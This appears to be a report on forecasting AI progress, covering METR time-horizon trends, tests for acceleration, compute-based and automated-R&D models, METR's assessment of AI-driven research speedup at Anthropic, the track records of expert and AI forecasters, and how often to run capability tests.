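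An error in the starting value has a fairly small effect on the forecast. If the model's true horizon is 32 hours, the wait shortens by one doubling time. The threshold usually matters more, because people disagree about it by larger factors. If replacing a researcher takes a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year, the wait grows by another 12 months at the central doubling time.

The choice of measure can matter even more. Naam calculates that 80% horizons on OpenAI's real work are 33 times shorter than benchmark trends imply. If that ratio stayed fixed, models would reach any given horizon on real work about 18 months after reaching it on the benchmark. Naam thinks the gap is growing. If so, the benchmark's doubling time is too short to use for real work.

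### Which years to include

In January, METR estimated that the time horizon of AI systems doubles every 196 days using data since 2019, every 131 days using data since 2023, and every 89 days using data since 2024. Depending only on which start date is used, going from a time horizon of 16 hours to one of 200 hours would take nearly two years, 16 months or 11 months.

A late start leaves out years when developers built models differently, but it also leaves fewer models to fit. For evenly spaced results, the standard error of the slope is roughly

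$$SE \approx \frac{\sqrt{12}\,\sigma}{T\sqrt{n}}$$

where σ is the typical scatter around the line, T is the length of the period and n is the number of models. Halving the period usually halves the number of models too, which makes the slope about 2.8 times less certain. An analyst who tries several start dates and keeps the steepest line will also tend to find an acceleration in data that has none.

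METR's first paper can be used for a small backtest, which checks a forecasting method against results it didn't use. The headline doubling time in March 2025 was seven months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, METR also noted that progress might have sped up in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months, but based that estimate on only six data points.

OpenAI's o3, released the next month, had a horizon of 121 minutes on the revised suite. Projected ten months forward from o3, to the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the seven-month trend would have given 5.4 hours and the faster trend 8 to 20 hours. METR measured just under 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The faster trend was closer, despite having less data behind it, but METR's interval for Opus 4.6 started at 5.3 hours, so this one result can't rule out the slower trend.

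The same post predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. Developers could expand reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of the budget, but after that it can presumably grow only about as fast as the budget.

### Testing for a break in the trend

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves on four measures of ability. The slowest-growing is a straight line, and the fastest is a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to early data and checked its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This is a stricter test than checking which curve best fits past data, because a flexible curve can fit the noise in that data and still predict badly.

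Progress sped up on three of the measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, and an index of maths tests. Two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions for these measures. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

The fourth measure, based on the unusual machine-learning problems in WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change. The three measures that did show acceleration consist mostly of maths and programming, where a program can check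 the answers.

The two-line model also had the benefit of hindsight. A forecaster in early 2024 wouldn't have known that reasoning models were coming, so the backtest can't show that anyone could have predicted the acceleration. Several other upward-bending curves did nearly as well as the two lines over six months, but their five-year forecasts would be very different, and we can't use the backtest to choose between them.

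A larger acceleration shows up sooner. Suppose the best ECI score has been rising by 15 points a year, and individual records typically land 2.5 points above or below the trend. If progress doubles in speed, after four months the scores will be 5 points above the old trend, which is twice the usual scatter. If progress speeds up by 30%, reaching that gap takes more than a year. This assumes that the old trend is known exactly, so in practice the wait is longer. A moderate acceleration can therefore go unnoticed for a year, and a single very good model is weak evidence of an acceleration.

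In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noted that outside estimates put Claude Mythos Preview on the faster trend that Epoch AI says began in early 2024. He thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress by much.

### Turning index points into hours

Because METR's suite can't measure the longest horizons reliably, forecasters often estimate them from the ECI, which covers more models. Ho and colleagues fitted the conversion to about 60% of the models that had both values and checked it on the rest:

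$$\text{horizon in minutes} = e^{\,3.69\,C-4.58}$$

C is capability on the original scale. GPT-5's C of 2.65 converts to a time horizon of 181 minutes, while METR measured 138 minutes on its old task suite and 214 on the next one. The time horizon doubles with each 0.19-unit increase in C. That is about 4.5 points on the present ECI scale, close to the common rule of 5 points per doubling.

Ho and colleagues used the formula to forecast a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks, about an 11-fold range. Uncertainty about how fast capability is growing (0.45 to 0.67 units a year) would by itself produce a range that wide after three years, so the interval doesn't seem to account for errors in the conversion or for a change in the trend. Their text gives a doubling time of about five months, but the calculation in their footnote gives four. Over three years,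 that difference changes the horizon by a factor of 3.5.

The conversion is exponential, so small errors in it grow quickly. GPT-6 Astra's ECI is 17 points higher than GPT-5's. From a starting horizon of 214 minutes, that gap converts to 38 hours if the horizon doubles every 5 points, and 68 hours if it doubles every 4. Ho and colleagues fitted their formula when the best horizons were a few hours, so nobody knows whether it still holds at these lengths. The ECI and METR's chart also both rely heavily on tasks that a program can mark, so a converted horizon is not an independent check on METR's chart.

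### Models with causes in them

A trend line doesn't include the reasons for progress, so it can't show what would happen if one of them changed. Compute-based models try to include them. The best known early one is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on "biological anchors" for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, and then when somebody could afford it:

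$$\text{spending} \times \text{FLOP per dollar} \times \text{gain from algorithms} \ \ge\ \text{compute required}$$

She based her estimate of the requirement on several comparisons with biology. If a brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second, it does about 10²⁴ in 30 years. At the other extreme, the nervous systems of all animals in evolutionary history might have done 10⁴¹ operations. Her median date was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

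The forecast was by far most sensitive to the compute requirement. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold a year, going from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ takes more than 14 years. The low figure, to which Cotra had given little weight, has already failed as a standalone forecast, because Grok 4 used about 500 times as much compute. According to Sarma and colleagues, the central estimates of compute-based models were in the 2030s by early 2026. They also warn that the influential models lack independent validation and that too few AI forecasts have reached their target dates to test anyone's calibration.

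The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has a model that uses AI's own results, as measured by METR's time horizons, to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The model then simulates the automation of research taste, which is the judgement about which experiments are worth running, and how automating both coding and research taste would affect further progress.

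In December 2025, the AI Futures model's typical dates were May 2031 for the Automated Coder (full automation of coding) and July 2034 for superintelligence, according to a Japanese technology column (一色, 2026, *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*). The Automated Coder date was three to five years later than in the previous model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes much of the delay to lower expectations of how far AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group behind the model, had a personal median of late 2029 and moved it to mid-2028 a few months later.

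The most sensitive assumption is whether each doubling of the horizon is easier or harder than the last. If the next doubling takes time d and each one after it takes q times as long as the one before, m doublings take

$$T = d\,\frac{1-q^m}{1-q}$$

Ten doublings would turn a time horizon of 16 hours into about eight working years. If the first doubling takes four months, all ten take 40 months if each takes as long as the one before (q = 1), 26 months if each takes 10% less time (q = 0.9), and 64 months if each takes 10% more (q = 1.1). According to a critique on Longterm Wiki, changing the corresponding setting in the AI Futures model can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's data leave the setting far too uncertain to narrow that range much. The critique suggests using rough estimates of uplift instead, arguing that they measure AI's effect on research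 more directly.

Thomas Kwa built a simpler version of the AI Futures model for METR, with only eight parameters. In February 2026, METR reported that this version projected 99% automation of AI research and development around 2032. Having fewer parameters makes it easier to see which assumption is responsible for a date. But the model treats programming and research taste as one skill, even though agents are clearly better at programming.

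### When AI's help becomes self-sustaining

All of these dates depend on how much AI speeds up its own development, and a simple model gives the conditions under which that speedup would sustain itself. Let g be the growth rate of software quality, meaning how much ability a developer gets from the same chips. Good ideas get harder to find, so research effort has to keep growing to hold g constant. If each doubling of effort produces r doublings of quality, and effort grows at rate n, then over the long run g = rn.

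Better AI also adds to the effort. Call the growth from hiring and new chips n₀, and suppose that a 1% improvement in software raises research effort by a%. Then n = n₀ + ag, which gives

$$g = \frac{r\,n_0}{1-ra}$$

AI's help makes progress 1.25 times as fast if ra is 0.2, twice as fast if it is 0.5, and five times as fast if it is 0.8. When ra reaches 1, progress can continue even if the company stops hiring and buying chips, and above 1 each improvement comes sooner than the last. AI could therefore double the pace of research without the process being self-sustaining. The loop can also start weak and grow stronger, because a rises as AI takes over more of the work.

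Limited compute for experiments may slow the loop. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt models progress as proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If AI did all the labour, and its output grew in step with software quality while research compute stayed fixed, a would be 0.55, and the process would be self-sustaining only if r were above 1.8. Measuring r requires knowing how fast algorithms improve, and estimates of this rate vary from about twofold to 60-fold a year.

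The formula also describes the pace of progress after it has settled. A sudden rise in researchers' productivity can cause a burst of progress that fades as they use up the easier ideas. In the first year, such a burst could look just like a lasting acceleration.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study so far of how much AI speeds up a developer's research. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and records of AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

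METR compared how fast Anthropic's models had improved before and after October 2025, using the company's private version of the ECI. The rate of improvement since then was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Under other reasonable analysis choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

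The result depends partly on models that outsiders can't test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model because METR's includes data from new unreleased models. Mowshowitz argues in thezvi that the public models alone could still be explained by a one-off jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace.

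When METR included every developer's models, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Two possible reasons are that Anthropic's early scores on the index are too low and that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The estimate is the ratio of recent growth to earlier growth, so a low baseline raises it. Recent growth of 19 points a year is 1.9 times an earlier rate of 10 points, but only 1.4 times a rate of 13.6. METR says that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, and Naam says that much of the company's acceleration came from catching up with the frontier. Both points suggest that 1.9 is a poor guide to the whole industry.

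The staff's own estimates are far higher. In informal polls on Slack, users of the strongest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats this as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers, and a speedup for individuals doesn't mean the company speeds up by the same amount. Under Greenblatt's rule, a true 12-fold gain in labour with no extra compute would make progress 3.9 times as fast, which is above the top of METR's range.

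METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal.

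The redactions weaken the forecast most. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and readers can't examine the analysis because Anthropic removed it.

### Whether Anthropic passed its own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains its two conditions. Progress has to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automated research has to be a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already passed the threshold. She works at METR but didn't take part in the study or see the unredacted report.

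The company had been more cautious. In August its public risk report said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2 and more likely too high than too low, but it called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In September Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 or more, according to thezvi.

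METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it might be about to meet the threshold. The measurements give an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so they don't show whether the company is above or below 2. Whether a rule that takes effect at exactly 2 applies will therefore depend on who has the burden of proof.

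### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the present acceleration, though it calls that figure substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. But most research compute goes to experiments rather than final training runs, so a company could speed up its research by running more experiments even if its training runs grew no faster.

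Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, builds on this possibility. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to expand its research compute by the same factor. If it does, Greenblatt's rule attributes 55% of the combined gain to labour and 45% to compute. Multiplying METR's 80% by labour's 55% share attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI.

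On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a 1.9-fold speedup is a factor of 1.67. Tadepalli splits this into a factor of 1.33 from AI's work and 1.26 from extra compute. He infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives. If the company couldn't get enough chips, or could get them only by taking them from paying customers, it may have expanded its experiments less, and AI's share would be larger.

The two figures also partly measure different things. By Tadepalli's own reasoning, Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made it worth having. Without AI, it would have lost both gains, so METR's 80% could still be right for that case. Tadepalli's lower figure is more useful to a regulator who wants to know what a limit on research compute would achieve. In the feedback formula, speedups of 1.67-fold and 1.33-fold give ra values of about 0.4 and 0.25. Both would be well below the self-sustaining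 level of 1 if the present pace has settled.

According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis doesn't settle how much of the rest came from AI. Spending can explain the acceleration only if its growth also sped up, because a budget that grows fourfold every year can support steady progress but doesn't explain why progress would get faster. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

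### The dates after the study

METR's study led the AI Futures Project to bring its forecast dates forward sharply in November 2026. Its forecasters now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could take over AI research, in 2027. One of them, Eli Lifland, had previously put his median at about 2030. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes them, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

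The forecasters name METR's report as their biggest source, so any error in its baseline also affects the dates they forecast. Their new forecasts and METR's finding are therefore not independent evidence that progress is speeding up.

Cotra's naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Simple arithmetic can produce such a forecast. METR estimates that Anthropic made about two years of progress, at the old rate, in the last year. If the next two years' worth takes six months, the two after that take three months, and the time keeps halving, the total never exceeds 12 months. If each step instead takes 80% as long as the one before, the limit is four years, and at 90% it is nine.

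The only evidence for halving is a single drop, from 24 months to 12, and METR attributes part of that drop to causes other than AI. A second year of data would help far more than a more elaborate model, but if the fastest forecasts are right, it would arrive too late to be useful.

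## Forecasts by experts, forecasters and AI systems, and their record

Many published forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive come from asking people, because people can consider things that a trend line leaves out, such as a law that is about to pass or a method that a researcher has just seen work. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys thousands of researchers who have published AI papers. They know the field, but the survey doesn't select them for skill at forecasting.

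The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys a standing panel of AI experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Superforecasters are people who have predicted geopolitical events unusually well. Most qualified through an earlier tournament and the rest through the website Good Judgment Open, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Experts explain their answers in writing and typically spend 44 minutes on each survey. Anyone can enter a probability on the website Metaculus and change it as news comes in. The site combines the entries into a community forecast.

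### What the question asks

In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050. That date assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the experts gave an 80% chance. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

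Without that assumption, the date is later. The chance by 2050 is 80% of 50%, or 40%. For an even chance overall, the conditional probability has to rise to 62.5%. The experts put that conditional probability at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, and a straight line between those points reaches 62.5% in about 2057. This estimate is rough because it treats the medians of a group as one person's beliefs.

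| Who answered | What has to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|
| FRI experts, 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| FRI superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI Digest survey for 2025 | The same, and more cheaply | 2030 |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | AGI, by the site's own criteria | 2033 |

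The Metaculus date comes from a forum post, *Situational Awareness* (2026), which describes its table as approximate. The post also gives 2040 as the date from what appears to be the AI Impacts survey, but that survey's date is 2047.

Different definitions explain only part of the spread. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, used nearly the same definition as AI Impacts and got a date 17 years earlier. It recruited its 421 forecasters mainly through X and its newsletter, and three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. They also answered more than a year after the AI Impacts survey, when reasoning models had already appeared. Sarma and colleagues report that even within one survey, reframing a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

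The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked what share of its panel would say in 2030 that slow, moderate or rapid progress best matched events. Its first results reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. But someone who is 95% sure that progress will be slow may still expect a fifth of the panel to choose another option. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a forum post, also objected that even the slowest scenario described something close to AGI. Comments on FRI's *Introducing LEAP* acknowledge that FRI corrected the report.

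### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecasts and what happened:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

AI Digest's median forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity in 2025. The figures were 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and 65% for model autonomy. All three resolved as yes:

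$$\frac{(0.60-1)^2+(0.30-1)^2+(0.65-1)^2}{3} = \frac{0.16+0.49+0.1225}{3} \approx 0.26$$

This is slightly worse than answering 50% each time. If the weapons rating had stayed the same, the score would have been 0.12, so whether these forecasters look skilled depends on one event.

Forecasters get the best (lowest) expected Brier score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, but 0.25 by saying 90%. Scores are comparable only on the same questions, because easy questions lower everyone's score. The Brier score also doesn't apply to forecasts of a single number, such as a benchmark result. For those, one can check how often the result falls within the range a forecaster gave.

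### Forecasts of test scores

AI Digest's survey gives the fullest one-year record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the results:

| | At the time of the survey | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
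| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The second figures for SWE-bench and FrontierMath are from OpenAI's o3. FrontierMath was much easier to forecast after o3 was announced, because the remaining rise to 40% was only 16 points, down from 38 when the top score was 2%.

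On Cybench, some forecasters expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores because such scores would draw scrutiny. On SWE-bench, forecasters may have been more accurate about the models than the result suggests, because the broken tasks that OpenAI's audit later found could have held scores down. Epoch AI's writer, however, had doubted that such tasks explained the shortfall.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel was much too cautious about coding. In late 2025 its median expert predicted a best score of 14% on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A reader noted that this meant solving five of 15 problems, and that earlier models had already solved three between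 them. The jump in ability was therefore probably smaller than the scores suggest.

In April and May 2026, FRI asked experts and superforecasters to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had already estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes.

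Cotra gave up on her forecast even faster. On 14 January she predicted that the best 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a 60% chance of between 15 and 40 hours. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, she called the forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. No measurement had yet passed 24 hours, so she was judging what would happen in the remaining ten months, and her forecast had not been proved wrong. Her change of mind is still informative because she had come third of 421 in AI Digest's survey.

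### Grading AI 2027

The *AI 2027* scenario made enough dated predictions in April 2025 for its authors to estimate how fast real events were moving compared with the scenario. For example, in the scenario the leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion by June 2025. OpenAI, then worth $300 billion, reached that valuation in October. By that measure, valuations rose at about a third of the predicted pace.

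The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress, averaged across categories, was at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. The SWE-bench score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, well below the predicted 85%, while OpenAI's annualized revenue of about $20 billion exceeded the predicted $18 billion. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of them were about computing, which therefore weighs heavily in that figure.

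The score for the time-horizon forecast depends heavily on which version of the forecast is used. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace in the corrected model but only 0.66 times the pace in the published curve, which contained an error. The forecast of how much AI would speed up research also scored poorly. A reply on Second Thoughts attributes this mostly to a lower estimate of how large the speedup had been at the start.

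Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) raised the estimate to 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and Kokotajlo used 75%. They had also dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one they missed on SWE-bench, so some of the increase may come from grading a different set of predictions. They considered their prediction about public concern over AI their biggest error. The scenario also predicted that China would merge its AI projects, which had not happened.

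Three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) infers from METR's Anthropic study that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast, which would be five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even the team's most aggressive model forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. These comparisons depend on METR's uncertain estimate, but if it is roughly right, the scenario team's forecasts went from too fast to too slow within a year.

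### Whether the errors lean one way

FRI's panels have mostly underestimated AI systems' test scores, and an earlier group also underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a reading test. Not all forecasters have underestimated AI, though. AI Digest's respondents were close on three of five tests, if SWE-bench counts as close, and too low on the other two. *AI 2027*'s forecasts for 2025 were mostly too high.

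Forecasters have erred in both directions on AI's real-world effects. They underestimated revenue by nearly half and overestimated public concern about threefold. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four of its five settled predictions as misses, including claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that agents would join the workforce in 2025. Because it deliberately collects the most prominent public predictions, its failure rate is weak evidence about careful forecasters, but it gives examples of work changing more slowly than predicted.

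Forecasts can also underestimate danger. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, most experts expected AI models to cross a biosecurity threshold no earlier than 2030, but the institute reports that models crossed it in early 2025. That threshold was for the models' own abilities, and Active Site's trial did not show that models from later in 2025 helped novices do more in a real laboratory.

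The experts in FRI's time-horizon survey seem to have assumed exponential growth at an outdated rate. Their forecast of a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months implies a doubling about every seven months, the pace METR had reported in 2025. This doesn't quite fit the common explanation that people read exponential trends as straight lines. Their longer forecast was even more cautious, with 2030 as the median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours. Extending their 2026 forecast in a straight line would reach eight hours in late 2028, and a seven-month doubling would reach it in autumn 2027. Some experts may have expected progress to slow, which is different from misreading a curve and may not be a mistake.

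Revenue forecasters also often assumed exponential growth but underestimated the rate. Many assumed revenue would grow two- to threefold a year, but it actually grew 4.8-fold. Even from the correct starting point of $6.4 billion, tripling would have given a forecast of only $19 billion.

Lack of forecasting skill explains less than one might expect about why forecasts underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY more than AI experts did. Knowing the field seems to help on only some questions, though. The two groups gave almost the same forecast for time horizons in 2026, and superforecasters expected the eight-hour horizon two years sooner than the experts did.

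The choice of tests may matter more. People who write forecasting questions prefer tests that models fail today but might soon pass, because a question about a test where scores will stay near zero is uninteresting. A forecaster who expects those tests to behave like an average hard problem will guess too low. This explanation is plausible but hard to check, because nobody publishes the tests they considered and rejected, and it doesn't account for the error on revenue.

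Some of the pattern could also be luck, because so few questions have resolved. The results on the five tests in AI Digest's survey are not independent, because one strong model can raise several scores at once. Short-range accuracy is also a weak guide to whose AGI forecasts are right. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected them later.

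When a forecast is for a distant date, its revisions give some evidence of how good it is before the outcome is known. If forecasters can predict that they will move their date earlier, they should move it now. Between AI Impacts surveys a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. thezvi argues that forecasters should have made many of November's revisions months before METR's report. But revisions haven't all been toward earlier dates. *AI 2027* moved its dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026.

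### AI systems as forecasters

Language models are becoming a cheap alternative to human panels. In October 2025, the best model on ForecastBench, FRI's test of real-world forecasting, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026). A forecaster would get the model's score by always giving 68% to the outcome that occurs, and the superforecasters' score by giving it 72%.

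By July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) judged that AI systems had probably reached parity with top forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, explains that parity here means "statistically indistinguishable", which leaves room for a small gap. The economist Tyler Cowen's earlier prediction that AI would match top forecasters in one or two years looks much closer than the statistician Nate Silver's prediction of 10 to 15 years. FRI's *How well can large language models predict the future* recounts both predictions.

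On 5 September 2026 an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the winner's developer spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the system. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered only about four months.

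The scoring also rewards entrants whose forecasts are accurate for longest, which favours a program that can watch every question all day. In the spring cup, one of Metaculus's own bots ranked 33rd of 1,130 people, but only 33rd of the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions. A bot that beats individual people may still not beat their combined forecast. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would pass its community by April and its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

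AI systems look much worse at predicting science. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on questions built from 4,760 scientific advances. GPT-5.4 picked the right technical approach from four options 79% of the time, but did no better than chance at predicting whether an advance would happen. All six models scored between 45% and 53% on those yes-or-no questions, below the 57% they would have scored by always answering "no". They also predicted dates that were too late, by an average of 9.5 months for GPT-5.4 and 36 months for the older GPT-4o.

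The forecasts look late partly because the test includes only advances that had appeared by March 2026. An advance that took until 2029 could not be included, so even a well-calibrated forecaster would look late. The near-chance results are harder to dismiss, though the questions are often about very specific findings and the models had no web search in the main test. Letting them search older material helped but didn't remove the problem.

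No one seems to have published a score for how well AI systems forecast AI progress. Success on four-month news questions is weak evidence that a system can predict when AGI will arrive, and forecasts of events years away will take years to score.

Policy questions are often conditional, such as how much a limit on training compute would delay a capability. About a year ago, FRI found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts interviewed for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* in November thought that AI systems still trailed top superforecasters on such questions.

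## Setting thresholds and dates for new tests

Forecasts of AI progress are too unreliable for developers and governments to prepare for one predicted date, so many of them use thresholds. They define a capability that would call for action, choose a test that a model with that capability should pass, and set an alarm at a lower level to leave time to prepare. They then have to test again before a new model could get from the alarm to the threshold.

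### How long the next test can wait

Suppose testers measure cyber capability by time horizon. In the worst case, today's best model is just below the alarm level A, so nobody reacts. If horizons double every d months and it takes s months to run the tests and put safeguards in place, the longest safe wait before the next test is

$$\Delta = d\,\log_2\frac{H}{A} - s$$

where H is the horizon at the threshold. Take a threshold of 16 hours, an alarm at 4 hours and three months for testing and safeguards. The margin is fourfold, or two doublings.

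| Doubling time | Longest wait with a fourfold margin | Margin needed to test every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 13 months | 2.2× |
| 4.7 months | 6.4 months | 3.8× |
| 3 months | 3 months | 8× |

The first two doubling times are real estimates from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The institute estimated 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. A developer that chose yearly tests in November would have needed to test about twice as often by February.

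Leaving out any one model moved the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but the next two models AISI reported on, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above the trend. Setting the interval by the fastest plausible doubling time is therefore safer than setting it by the best estimate.

The formula also assumes smooth progress. If a single model can reach twice the level the trend predicts, the fourfold margin shrinks to twofold, and the longest wait at a 4.7-month doubling time drops from 6.4 months to 1.7. So developers should test every new model before they use it widely, regardless of the schedule. Scheduled tests are still useful for older models, which can improve through better harnesses and further training.

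An alarm also needs a stated token budget, since AISI's estimates for the best models, made at different budgets, were two hours and 14 hours, one below a 4-hour alarm and the other above it. The alarm also has to be set at a level the test can measure. The longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. The suite therefore can't show whether a model has passed 16 hours, although it could have shown one passing 4 hours.

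### Ruling a capability in or out

AISI's The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a small company network. It has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, doing so in 3 of 10 runs.

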